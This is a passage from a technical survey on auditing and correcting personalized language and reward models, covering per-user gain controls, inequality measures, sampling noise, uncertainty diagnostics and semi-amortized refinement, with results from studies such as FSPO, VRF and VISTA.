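If a predictor is unreliable outside its training population, a provider can try to broaden that population. Tan and colleagues varied the number of training users from 20 to 100 percent of those available, and the number of profile clusters they came from between 10 and 50. Adding users made almost no difference, but drawing them from more clusters raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about .508 to .560 on the held-out users in the classification tasks. This fits the breakdown of the loss above. With thousands of training users, the error from sampling users is already small, and adding more people of the same kinds hardly reduces it. Adding new kinds of people broadens the population, so fewer future users fall outside it.

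*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar effect for tasks instead of users. The study trained a hypernetwork on between 4 and 512 domains to output a LoRA adapter from a single query, and compared it with one LoRA adapter shared by all queries. The hypernetwork was consistently better on familiar domains. On unseen domains, the shared adapter did about as well when there were few training domains, but did worse by comparison as their number grew. By analogy, a hypernetwork trained on a few kinds of users may do little better than a shared adapter for a new kind of user.

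The same study suggests that limiting a hypernetwork's output can make it safer on new inputs. Khan and colleagues trained on datasets about mathematics, code, science and medicine and tested on seven other benchmarks. A hypernetwork that could output any adapter did worse than the shared adapter for three of five language models. One that could only mix 50 ready-made adapters did better for all five, though it also had more training. For an unfamiliar user, mixing keeps the model close to adapters known to work, but it also limits the range of adapters the user can get.

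Synthetic users are a cheap way to broaden a training population. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to personalize answers for up to 1,500 invented people, whose descriptions varied in age, gender and place of residence. During training, the model receives a few of a person's choices in its prompt and learns, for another question, to favor the response that person would prefer. The most accurate version first writes a description of the user, then bases its answer on that description. Like GPO, the model adapts to a new user without changing its weights.

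Singh and colleagues found that the synthetic data needed to be both diverse and consistent. They had several models answer each question from different viewpoints, which lowered the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71. They made the choices more consistent by adding details to vague persona descriptions until each persona's preferences were clear. The entropy of the preference labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13.

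On synthetic users and questions that were not in the training data, judges preferred the personalized answers to the base model's 82.6 percent of the time, or 90.3 percent with the written description. VPL reached 67.3 percent. A separate test on reviews included users who combined known preferences in new ways, such as wanting reviews that are both positive and long. With eight choices in the prompt, the win rate was 80.4 percent for users in the training data and 73.6 percent for the new combinations. The untrained base model's win rate, given the same eight choices, also fell, from 69.1 to 59.1 percent. The new combinations were therefore probably harder in themselves, so the drop is not clear evidence that unfamiliarity made personalization worse.

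Singh and colleagues also tested the model with 50 real people and 11 questions. Participants preferred its answers over the base model's 68 percent of the time, and over those of a model fine-tuned without personalization 72 percent of the time. This is encouraging, since the training data contained no real users. However, the researchers recruited participants evenly across genders and continents, two traits they had also used to create the synthetic users. They had also regenerated training data when users disagreed too much, which would tend to remove the most unusual preferences. The study shows that training on synthetic users can transfer to roughly similar real people, but it provides little evidence about people whose preferences were not simulated.

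## How to detect users the predictor fails

Average accuracy can rise while some users get worse results than they would without personalization, so an audit has to examine users individually or in small groups. It can check in turn whether personalization helps a user, whether the benefit depends on that user's own data, and whether per-user fitting would do better.

### Comparing each user with no personalization

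A predictor's accuracy for a user is hard to interpret without a non-personalized baseline. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) contains pairs of responses that are both of high general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best reward model chose correctly up to 76 percent of the time without any information about the user, because what individuals want often overlaps with what most people want. A personalized model with 70 percent accuracy on these pairs would be well above chance but less accurate than that non-personalized model.

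Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a criterion for models that use personal attributes such as age and sex. Let $h_0$ be a generic model trained without these attributes, $h_g$ the personalized model with the attributes of group $g$, and $R_g$ the expected error for people in that group. The criterion requires, for all groups $g$ and $g'$,

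$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'})$$

The first condition is that no group should do worse because its data is used, and the second is that no group should do better by pretending to be another group.

In one example, they trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, with and without age and sex. The error rates on the training data were:

| Group | People | Generic model | Personalized model |
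|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Personalization lowered the overall error by one point but raised it for young men and older women. These two increases amount to only about five people. On test data, however, personalization raised the overall error by one point, and the worst-affected group did 9.6 points worse.

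A model that is too simple can cause such harm. Suppose young men and older women have a condition, while young women and older men do not. A linear model that adds one adjustment for being young and another for being female has to predict the condition for young women, who get both adjustments. In a constructed example of this kind by Suriyakumar and colleagues, personalization cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 fall on young women, for whom the generic model made none. Optimizing this model separately for each group would remove the errors, but so would adding a term for the combination of age and sex. Harm relative to the baseline is therefore not enough to establish an amortization gap.

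To apply the first condition to individual users, an auditor can calculate each user's gain on held-out data, where $\ell_u(0)$ is the loss without an adaptation:

$$G_u = \ell_u(0) - \ell_u(\hat{a}_u)$$

A negative gain means that personalization harms the user. Even the average gain can be negative. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared five personalized reward models on simulated users from PersonalLLM. In the most diverse population, a model without personal information was 90.4 percent accurate and beat four of the five, which scored between 86.6 and 89.0 percent. Ma and colleagues tested five methods in three subject areas, with and without the user's profile. Adding the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an eight-billion-parameter model but lowered it in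 10 of 15 with a three-billion-parameter model.

A personalized policy may do worse in practice than treating everyone the same, as Li and Brunskill (2026) point out in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, because developers have to estimate both policies from limited data. In theory, the best personalized policy is never worse, since it could treat everyone the same. The paper's test uses historical data to check whether personalization would beat the best single choice for everyone. This helps a provider decide whether to personalize, but it does not identify which users personalization would make worse off.

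### Swapping adaptations between users

A predictor can produce a positive gain without having learned anything about the user. In Profile-to-PEFT's tests, adapters generated from a random person's profile kept about 90% of the improvement on product ratings. Two controls can distinguish a generic improvement from a personal one.

The population-average control gives everyone the same adaptation, $\bar{a}$. It splits the gain into two parts:

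$$G_u = \underbrace{\ell_u(0) - \ell_u(\bar{a})}_{\text{generic}} + \underbrace{\ell_u(\bar{a}) - \ell_u(\hat{a}_u)}_{\text{personal}}$$

The generic part includes whatever helps all users, such as learning the format of a film tag. If the personal part is near zero, the predictor adds almost no personalization for this user, and if it is negative, the predictor has inferred their preferences incorrectly.

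For LoRA adapters, one has to average the products $BA$ rather than $B$ and $A$ separately. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so two adapters with identical effects can have matrices that average to zero. The average of latent vectors may lie in a region where the reward model had no training data, in which case it is safer to train one shared adaptation on everyone's data.

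The shuffled-user control gives user $u$ the adaptation predicted for another user, and repeats this with several other users' adaptations. If performance does not fall, the predicted adaptation is not specific to $u$. This resembles the second condition of Suriyakumar and colleagues, but theirs compares each group with every other group. Doing the same for 1,000 individual users would take 999,000 comparisons, so averaging over a few randomly chosen users' adaptations is more practical.

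The shuffled-user control is easier to pass than a comparison with the population average, because another user's adaptation can do harm. Suppose an adaptation is a single number, the loss is squared error, and the predictor gives half of all users +1 and the other half -1. A user whose ideal value is 0.2 gets +1, for a loss of 0.64. A randomly chosen user's adaptation would give an average loss of 1.04, so the user's own adaptation seems useful. But the population average of 0 would give a loss of 0.04. The predictor gets the direction right but overshoots so far that the user would be better off with the population average.

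If a dialect writer's own adapter beats one from a random donor but not one from another writer of the same dialect, the predictor has probably learned about the dialect but little about the individual. Kim and Kim's swap test, which reverses a user's choices, only checks whether the encoder reacts to those choices at all.

### Fitting and comparing

The controls can show that a predicted adaptation is poor, but not whether a better one was available. To find out, an auditor can fit adaptations for a sample of users and compare them with the predicted ones.

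1. Sample users from across the range of support rates, history lengths and languages. Include extra users from rare groups, and correct for this when calculating population averages.
2. Split each user's data into an input set and a held-out set.
3. Predict an adaptation from the input set.
4. Fit an adaptation of the same kind to the same input set, with all shared parameters fixed. Start once from the prediction and once from the population average, and keep the result with the lower objective.
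5. Score both versions on the same held-out items and calculate the per-user gap, $\Delta_u$.

The fitting objective should include a penalty that represents what the predictor knows about other users. A simple version is

$$\tilde{a}_u = \arg\min_a \Big[\sum_{i \in \text{input}} \ell_i(a) + \lambda \|a - \bar{a}\|^2\Big]$$

The auditor can choose $\lambda$ by setting aside part of the input sets. Choosing it on the held-out sets would make fitting look better than it is. If the fitted version has a higher objective than the prediction on the input set, the optimizer has failed and the comparison cannot be used to judge the predictor.

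The results fall into four types. The accuracies below are invented for illustration, with a non-personalized baseline of 60 percent for each user.

| Gap and fit | Predicted | Fitted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, good fit | 74 | 75 | Prediction works for this user. |
| Large gap, good fit | 58 | 73 | The user's data reveal the preference, but the predictor misses it. |
| Small gap, bad fit | 61 | 61 | Something other than amortization prevents personalization from helping. |
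| Large gap, bad fit | 48 | 56 | The predictor does harm, and fitting reduces the harm without producing a benefit. |

A large gap with a good fit is the clearest evidence of an amortization failure, and refining the prediction on the user's own data is most promising in this case. If the fit is bad, further experiments can narrow down the cause. If fitting on more of the user's data helps, the input set was too small. If a larger family of adaptations helps, the original family was too narrow. If neither helps, the shared model may be unable to judge what this user cares about, or the user's choices may be inconsistent. A clearly negative gap, where the predicted version performs better, usually means that the optimizer overfitted or that its penalty was a poor substitute for the predictor's prior.

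Fitting a sample of users is practical even if fitting every user is not. Lee and colleagues tested methods that optimize a user's weights on shared reward functions. These methods took 83 to 114 milliseconds per user, so fitting 1,000 users would take under two minutes. Tan and colleagues measured 20 seconds per LoRA adapter, so fitting 1,000 adapters would take less than six hours.

The closest published comparison fitted CoPL's user embeddings by optimization but reported only the average, so it does not show which users had large gaps.

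### Measures of inequality

An auditor who has accuracies for hundreds of users needs a way to summarize them. Zhao, Ni and colleagues used four measures. Worst-group accuracy is the average accuracy in the group with the lowest average. The other three have standard definitions, where $q_u$ is the accuracy for user $u$, $s_u$ the support rate, $N$ the number of users, and a bar marks an average:

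$$\text{CV} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(q)}{\bar{q}}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |q_i - q_j|}{2N^2\,\bar{q}}, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\sum_u (s_u - \bar{s})(q_u - \bar{q})}{\sum_u (s_u - \bar{s})^2}$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference in accuracy between two users, divided by the same mean. The slope estimates how much accuracy rises with the support rate.

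Worst-group accuracy depends on how the auditor forms the groups. A group with an average accuracy of 75 percent can include people at 40 percent, and a failure that affects a few people in each of several groups may not appear at all.

The coefficient of variation (CV) and the Gini coefficient can be calculated without grouping users, but they don't identify who is badly served. Suppose 90 users have an accuracy of 80 percent and 10 have 50 percent. The CV is 0.117 and the Gini coefficient is 0.035, whether the 10 have rare tastes, short histories or nothing in common. Both measures would fall to zero if everyone's accuracy dropped to 50 percent. They also change if the auditor uses error rates instead of accuracy. Here, the CV would be 0.39 and the Gini coefficient 0.117, both more than three times as high.

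The slope relates failures to rare preferences, but it misses other causes. It can be zero even when every user with a short history gets bad predictions. It also does not isolate the effect of personalization. On Personal-LLM, the model without personalization had a slope of 0.77, close to VPL's 0.74. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is bound to do better for users who agree with the majority. The slope of the gap $\Delta_u$ on the support rate is more informative for studying amortization.

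The measures can also give conflicting results. VPL was slightly fairer than no personalization by slope, but less fair by CV (0.217 against 0.192) and Gini coefficient (0.117 against 0.102).

### How sampling noise looks like inequality

If a user's true accuracy is $q$ and the auditor tests $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

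With 16 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of a user's measured accuracy is 11.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 233 pairs. The PRISM users in the tests by Lee and colleagues had about nine held-out pairs each, which gives a standard error of 16 points at 62 percent accuracy. Pairs from the same conversation resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

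Noise can make the predictor appear to fail some users even when it fails none. Of 1,000 users who all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, about 26 would score below 50 percent on 16 pairs. Their low scores would be due to chance, and any other explanation an auditor gave for them would be wrong. A simple safeguard is to select low-scoring users on one half of their held-out data and measure their accuracy again on the other half.

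Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that noise inflates commonly used measures of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups. For the variance, the inflation has an exact form. If $\mu_k$ is the true performance for group $k$ out of $K$, $Y_k$ the measured performance and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

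The correction subtracts an estimate of the last term. The same formula holds for individual users. On Personal-LLM, for example, P-RLHF had an average accuracy of 86.5 percent and a CV of 0.146, so the variance of its users' accuracies was about 0.0159. Each user had only 20 test pairs, so noise contributed about 0.0053 of that variance, or a third. Subtracting it lowers the CV to about 0.12.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise term twice when they calculate intervals. On an income dataset, uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

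Comparing two adaptations on the same pairs reduces the noise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the adaptations disagree on 10 percent of pairs and are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference with 16 pairs is 7.9 points. It would be about 16 points if each were tested on a separate set of 16 pairs. Comparing losses can reduce the noise further, because a loss also reflects how close each decision was.

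Even the best test needs a minimum amount of data. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, consider a test that has to distinguish a benefit of at least $\epsilon$ for every group from no benefit for at least one. For $d$ equally large groups and right-or-wrong outcomes, the worst-case error probability can only be as low as $v$ if each group has at least

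$$m = \frac{\log\big(1 + 4d(1-2v)^2\big)}{\log(1 + \epsilon^2)}$$

observations. With two groups, a 10-point benefit and an error probability of 25 percent, $m$ is about 110. If each of 1,024 users counts as a separate group, it is about 700 pairs per user. Few people will ever label that many, so an audit cannot realistically certify that personalization helps every single user.

Cornelis and colleagues apply their bound to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will stay more than three days. Adding age and race lowered the overall error by 0.26 points but raised it by 2.16 points for nonwhite patients aged 18 to 45. For a required benefit of 0.2 points, the bound on the error probability exceeded 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Larger effects are easier to detect, so this doesn't mean that the 2.16-point loss was due to chance. For predicted length of stay,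 a continuous outcome, the bound was below 5 percent, which is another reason to compare losses where possible.

### Borrowing data to measure accuracy

Estimating a group's average accuracy takes much less data per user than estimating one user's accuracy. If true accuracies vary between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average accuracy of 100 rare-preference users, measured on 16 pairs each, has a standard error of only 1.5 points.

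A hierarchical model also improves the estimates for individuals by combining each user's measured accuracy $\hat{q}_u$ with the population average $\bar{q}$:

$$q_u^{\text{pooled}} = w_u\,\hat{q}_u + (1-w_u)\,\bar{q}, \qquad w_u = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the true spread between users and $\sigma_u$ the standard error for this user. Suppose the average is 70 percent, $\tau$ is 10 points, and a user scores 40 percent. With 16 pairs and a standard error of 11.5 points, $w_u$ is 0.43 and the pooled estimate is 57 percent. With 233 pairs, the pooled estimate is 42.5 percent.

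*SureMap* (2024) describes the extreme version, which gives every group the overall average. This estimate is biased unless all groups perform equally, but it can work well with small samples because it varies much less. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's own result with a regression estimate, and finds the combination consistently more precise than either alone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

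Pooling pulls unusual cases toward the average in an audit, just as it does in a predictor. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested a related method on simulated school assessments in which the smallest groups had about two students per state. Borrowing heavily from other groups made the intervals more likely to contain the true value, but increased the estimation error when those groups differed from the target group. In a personalization audit, pooling could hide a severe failure that affects a single user.

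An auditor can limit this by pooling each user's results toward those of people with a similar support rate, history length and language. The auditor can also report the raw and pooled results together and collect more choices from users whose two results differ widely.

### Warning signs in the predictor's uncertainty

Held-out choices are scarce, so an auditor also needs signs of which users to check. If the encoder outputs a distribution, a wide one indicates uncertainty about the user.

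Variational reward factorization (VRF), which Lee and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses this uncertainty to personalize a reward model. It turns each of a user's choices into a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then multiplies the Gaussians. In each dimension, the result has

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_u = \sigma_u^2 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

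The system compares this distribution with those of 8 or 12 learned preference types, each of which has its own reward function. The closer a type is to the user, the more weight its reward function gets. Personalizing for a new user takes only a forward pass.

To test VRF, Lee and colleagues divided new PRISM users into three groups with low, medium and high $\sigma_u$. VRF was more accurate than the other methods in every group. To audit the predictor, we also need to know how far VRF's own accuracy falls as $\sigma_u$ rises. If it hardly falls, $\sigma_u$ is a poor warning sign, however well VRF performs.

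The formula for $\sigma_u$ also doesn't account for contradictions between choices. If every choice has variance 1, ten choices give a variance of 0.1, whether they all point to +1 or half point to +1 and half to -1. In the second case, the encoder predicts with high confidence that the user is neutral. Lee and colleagues show a user with varied preferences who has a higher $\sigma_u$ than a more consistent user with the same number of choices. Since the formula ignores disagreement, this difference can only come from the variances of the individual choices.

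VRF has a second measure of uncertainty, which rises when the preference types that match a user disagree about a particular pair of responses. The model then moves its prediction toward 50 percent. For example, if the average score difference is 2, the predicted probability is 88 percent with no disagreement and 78 percent with a variance of 4 in that difference.

This usually improved calibration, meaning that stated probabilities were closer to actual frequencies. On PRISM, they differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for the non-personalized model. In one of the two TL;DR tests, however, VRF was slightly worse (12.2 against 11.6 points).

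A model can be well calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for a small group of users. Suppose a model assigns 80 percent confidence to every prediction, and is right about 83.2 percent of the time for 95 percent of users but only 20 percent of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy is 80 percent, so its overall calibration error is zero. An auditor should therefore check calibration separately by support rate and amount of data.

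### Checks from amortized Bayesian inference

Statisticians who use amortized inference have developed checks that need no held-out data. Simulation-based calibration tests an encoder on artificial users:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior.
2. Use the reward model to simulate choices for a user with this $z$.
3. Give the choices to the encoder and draw, say, 99 latent vectors from its output.
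4. In each dimension, record the rank of the true value among the 99 draws.

If the encoder outputs the exact posterior, all 100 ranks are equally likely. Its distributions are too narrow if very high and very low ranks are too common, and too wide if middle ranks are too common. A tilt toward high or low ranks indicates bias.

A good overall result can hide failures for some users, so an auditor may want to check subgroups. These must be defined by the simulated choices, such as their number or direction, and not by the true taste. Even exact inference pulls users with rare tastes toward the average, so their ranks are uneven even when the encoder has no fault.

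The check also depends on a meaningful prior. VPL gave its prior almost no weight in training, so latent vectors drawn from the prior may be very different from those of real users.

Importance weights test the encoder's output for one real user. The auditor draws latent vectors $z_1, \dots, z_S$ from the encoder's distribution $q$ and calculates

$$w_s = \frac{p(z_s)\,p(\text{choices} \mid z_s)}{q(z_s)}, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_s w_s\big)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2}$$

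If $q$ is the exact posterior, all weights are equal and the effective sample size (ESS) is $S$. If a few draws have most of the weight, $q$ is a poor match for the posterior. For example, if an encoder assigns 50 percent probability to a preference for short answers and the posterior probability is 90 percent, 100 draws have an ESS of about 61. The log of the average weight minus the average of the log weights estimates the inference gap, which is the divergence between $q$ and the posterior.

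This diagnostic can fail when the encoder is most wrong. If $q$ assigns 1 percent probability to a preference whose posterior probability is 90 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 draws from $q$ will all miss it. All the weights are then equal, and the encoder appears to be perfect. Drawing some latent vectors from the prior or from other users' distributions reduces this risk.

A hypernetwork that outputs a single adapter has no distribution to test, but an auditor can still check whether the adapter lowers the loss on the history that produced it. If the loss doesn't fall, that is a clear warning that the predictor has failed the user. A lower loss is only weak evidence that the adapter works, because the hypernetwork has already seen that history.

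### Confident and wrong about an unfamiliar user

An encoder's confidence is itself a learned prediction. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained networks on many small regression problems, each with 20 unknown coefficients and 10 to 30 observations. Each problem's coefficients came from a fixed list of 5, 10 or 50 possible sets. Deep Sets adds up its encodings of the observations, while Set Transformer compares the observations using attention. The table shows their squared errors and how often their 95 percent intervals contained the true coefficients. It also shows the error of ridge regression, which fits each problem separately with a penalty.

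| Possible sets | Ridge: error | Deep Sets: error | Deep Sets: coverage | Set Transformer: error | Set Transformer: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 98.0% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 92.8% | 0.10 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 31.5% | 2.37 | 62.3% |

With 50 possible sets, both networks were far too confident, and Deep Sets was less accurate than fitting each problem separately. Shreshtth and colleagues nonetheless conclude that both networks clearly beat ridge regression. The test problems came from the same population as the training problems, so a network can be overconfident even on problems like those it was trained on.

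An encoder's uncertainty estimates are even less trustworthy for users outside the training population, because training directly penalizes overconfidence only on users in the training data. In VRF, more choices always reduce the variance, even when the user fits none of the learned types.

Exact inference has the same problem if its prior is wrong. In the earlier example, a user has taste -3 in a population where 95 percent of tastes are +1 and 5 percent are -1. After five answers that average -3, exact inference assigns more than 99.9999999 percent probability to taste -1, so its variance is practically zero even though its estimate is off by 2. Simulation-based calibration would not reveal this error, because it only simulates users from the prior. Importance weights would not reveal it either, because they test whether the encoder matches the model's posterior, and here that posterior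 is wrong.

A misspecification test instead measures how likely this user's data are under the model as a whole. In the example, about four in a million users with taste -1 would give five answers averaging -3 or lower. Only 5 percent of the population has that taste, so about one user in five million overall would give such answers, and the test would flag this user. For a personalized reward model, an auditor can calculate how probable the user's choices are under the latent vectors of many training users and compare the result with the same figure for typical users.

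This test cannot detect users whose unusual preferences never came up in their choices. It also has little power when a user has made few choices, and it can flag people who are merely inconsistent. A very unusual profile embedding is even weaker evidence that the predictor fails a user, because in the tests of Profile-to-PEFT, the preferences of users with isolated profiles were not harder to predict on average.

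Another sign is disagreement within a deep ensemble, a set of predictors trained from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to diverge where the training data did not determine the answer. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of predictors, and they can all make the same mistake if the user's input looks ordinary.

Each of these signs misses some failures, so an auditor should use some of the labels to test users the signs don't flag. With enough labels for 200 users, for instance, testing 100 flagged users and 100 chosen at random from the rest would show how often the signs are right and roughly how many failures they miss.

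## Correcting the prediction for one user

When an audit finds a user for whom the predictor works poorly, the provider can correct that user's adaptation without retraining the predictor. If per-user fitting gave this user a much better result, the simplest correction is to run some of the optimization that prediction skipped.

### Predicting first, then optimizing

Semi-amortized refinement uses the predictor's output as the starting point for a short optimization:

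1. The predictor reads the user's data and outputs an adaptation $a_0 = f_\theta(x_u)$.
2. The system computes the loss $\ell_u$ on the same data and takes a gradient step that lowers it, with a penalty for moving away from the prediction:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k - \alpha\, \nabla_a\Big[\ell_u(a_k) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|a_k - a_0\|^2\Big]$$

3. After $K$ steps, the system stores $a_K$ and uses it for this user's requests.

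The correction leaves the shared model and the predictor fixed, so it affects no other user. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, the correction steps maximize the ELBO, which already penalizes divergence from the prior, so there is no separate penalty.

One experiment there used artificial sequences from a known model, with an estimated minimum loss of 19.63 nats. An encoder alone reached 21.77, and 20 optimization steps from a random start reached 22.33. An encoder followed by 20 steps reached 20.13, which removed about three quarters of the encoder's excess loss. The same number of steps helped little without a good starting point.

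The other main test used questions and answers from Yahoo. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The KL divergence from the prior is near zero if the latent vector carries no information.

| Method | Perplexity | KL from prior |
|---|---|---|
| No latent vector | 61.6 | – |
| Encoder only | 62.5 | 0.01 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 62.9 | 0.41 |
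| Encoder and 20 steps, trained separately | 62.7 | 7.80 |
| Encoder and 20 steps, trained together | 60.4 | 7.19 |

For the model in the last row, training differentiates through the refinement steps, so the encoder learns to output starting points from which the steps work well. This model's perplexity was 62.0 without refinement at test time, so the 20 steps lowered it by 1.6 points. Running more steps than in training did not lower it further.

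Refinement helped much less when it was added to a model trained without it. Forty refinement steps from a random start lowered the encoder-only model's perplexity from 62.7 to 62.3. That model had undergone posterior collapse, and optimizing a latent vector has little effect if the model doesn't use it.

Joint training is risky for providers who plan to refine predictions for only some users. Unless the training limited the size of the gradients, the model came to rely on the later steps and the encoder's first guesses became poor. Users who received unrefined predictions would then be worse off. Joint training also takes a lot of computation, since each update has to run backward through the model several times. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) keeps the training separate, which takes less computation. It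 updates the shared model with a weighted average over all the intermediate estimates instead of only the last one, and this consistently improved on ordinary refinement.

*Iterative Amortized Inference* replaces the gradient step with a learned one:

$$a_{k+1} = g_\phi\big(\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(a_k),\ a_k\big)$$

The network $g_\phi$ can learn suitable step sizes and may need fewer steps than ordinary gradient ascent. But it is another shared network trained on an average over cases, so unlike a sufficiently small gradient step, its steps are not guaranteed to improve the fit to the data of a user who differs from those in training.

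### How strongly to hold on to the prediction

In the two-taste population, the loss for one answer $y_i$ can be half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - a)^2$. If the system adds up this loss over a user's $n$ answers and optimizes fully, the refined estimate is

$$a = \frac{n\bar{y} + \lambda a_0}{n + \lambda}$$

The prediction counts as much as $\lambda$ additional answers. If $\lambda = 1$ and a user's five answers average -1, refinement moves the estimate from -0.03 to -0.84, close to the -0.998 that exact inference gives.

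For a user whose only answer is -1, refinement moves the estimate from 0.60 to -0.20. Exact inference gives 0.44, so the original estimate was more accurate. The change is in the wrong direction for the 72 percent of these users whose taste is +1. Across all users with this answer, refinement raises the expected squared error from 0.83 to 1.22.

The next table shows the expected squared error over all the answers that users might give.

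| Answers | Common taste: predicted | Common taste: refined | Rare taste: predicted | Rare taste: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.57 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

In every row, refinement helps users with the rare taste and harms the others, but the harm almost disappears by 20 answers. With five answers, refinement cuts the rare users' error by four fifths but raises the average error across all users from 0.10 to 0.17. The average rises because the refined estimate is also a straight-line function of $\bar{y}$, and the predictor was already the line with the lowest average error. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by average error would therefore make it as large as possible, which switches refinement off.

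When the answers average -1, $\lambda$ would have to be about 9 with one answer and 0.01 with five to reproduce exact inference. The penalty should therefore start high and fall quickly as consistent evidence accumulates. If $\ell_u$ is a sum, the data gain weight as $n$ grows even if $\lambda$ is constant, whereas if it is an average, their weight is $1/(1+\lambda)$ regardless of $n$.

Whether refinement helps depends on what the user's answers are, as well as how many there are. A user with the common taste might give five answers that average 0.4. The prediction is 0.66 and exact inference gives 0.998, but refinement lowers the estimate to 0.44. No positive $\lambda$ helps this user, because their answers are misleading.

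One solution is to refine a user's prediction only if the data clearly contradict it. Suppose the system does this for users whose five answers average below zero. This rule selects 98.7 percent of users with the rare taste and 1.3 percent of the others. The rare users' error falls from 1.00 to 0.20, the common users' error rises only from 0.05 to 0.06, and the population average improves from 0.10 to 0.07. With only one answer per user, the same rule would fail, because 78 percent of the users it selected would have the common taste.

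Real systems have no such obvious threshold. A developer can choose the penalty and the rule using held-out data from validation users, separately for different amounts of data, and check the results for users with low support rates as well as the average.

### VISTA

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) applies semi-amortized refinement to personalization. Its system infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model. The paper cites the amortization gap as the reason for refinement, since one encoder shared by the whole population may represent an individual poorly.

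The encoder pools text embeddings of a person's answers into a Gaussian over a latent vector with 32 dimensions. A small value model then scores the possible answers to other questions, given this vector. At inference, the system improves the encoder's mean $\mu_{u,0}$ with 100 steps of the optimizer Adam on

$$\mu_u^\star = \arg\min_\mu \Big[\mathcal{L}_{choice}(D_u; \mu, \theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\mu - \mu_{u,0}\|^2\Big]$$

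where $D_u$ are the person's answers and $\theta$ the value model's weights. Training alternates between refining the latent vectors with the value model fixed and updating the value model on the refined vectors, so that the model learns to work with them.

A hypernetwork turns the latent vector into a steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a frozen language model. All steering vectors have the same length, so they differ between users only in direction.

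Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on three datasets. Food2D has 300 simulated test users, each with 24 observed choices between meals, and noise in their choices limits accuracy to 66 percent. The World Values Survey (WVS) data come from 848 test respondents in the United States and the United Kingdom, with about 130 observed answers each. For the 858 Americans in PrimeX, the models use each person's 18 answers about the nature of the world to predict their other answers. The table shows the percentage of held-out answers that the value model and the steered language model predicted correctly with the person's own latent vector and with the population-average and shuffled-user controls.

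| Dataset | Value model: own | Value model: population | Value model: shuffled | Steered model: own | Steered model: population | Steered model: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D | 62.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| WVS | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| PrimeX | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 |

The person's own vector was significantly better than both controls in every case, so at least part of the gain is specific to that person. The gains are large on the simulated data and modest on the real surveys. On WVS, the steered model was 14 points less accurate than the value model, and less accurate even than the value model given no personal information. Most of the loss on this survey therefore occurs between the latent vector and the language model, and refining the vector cannot remove it.

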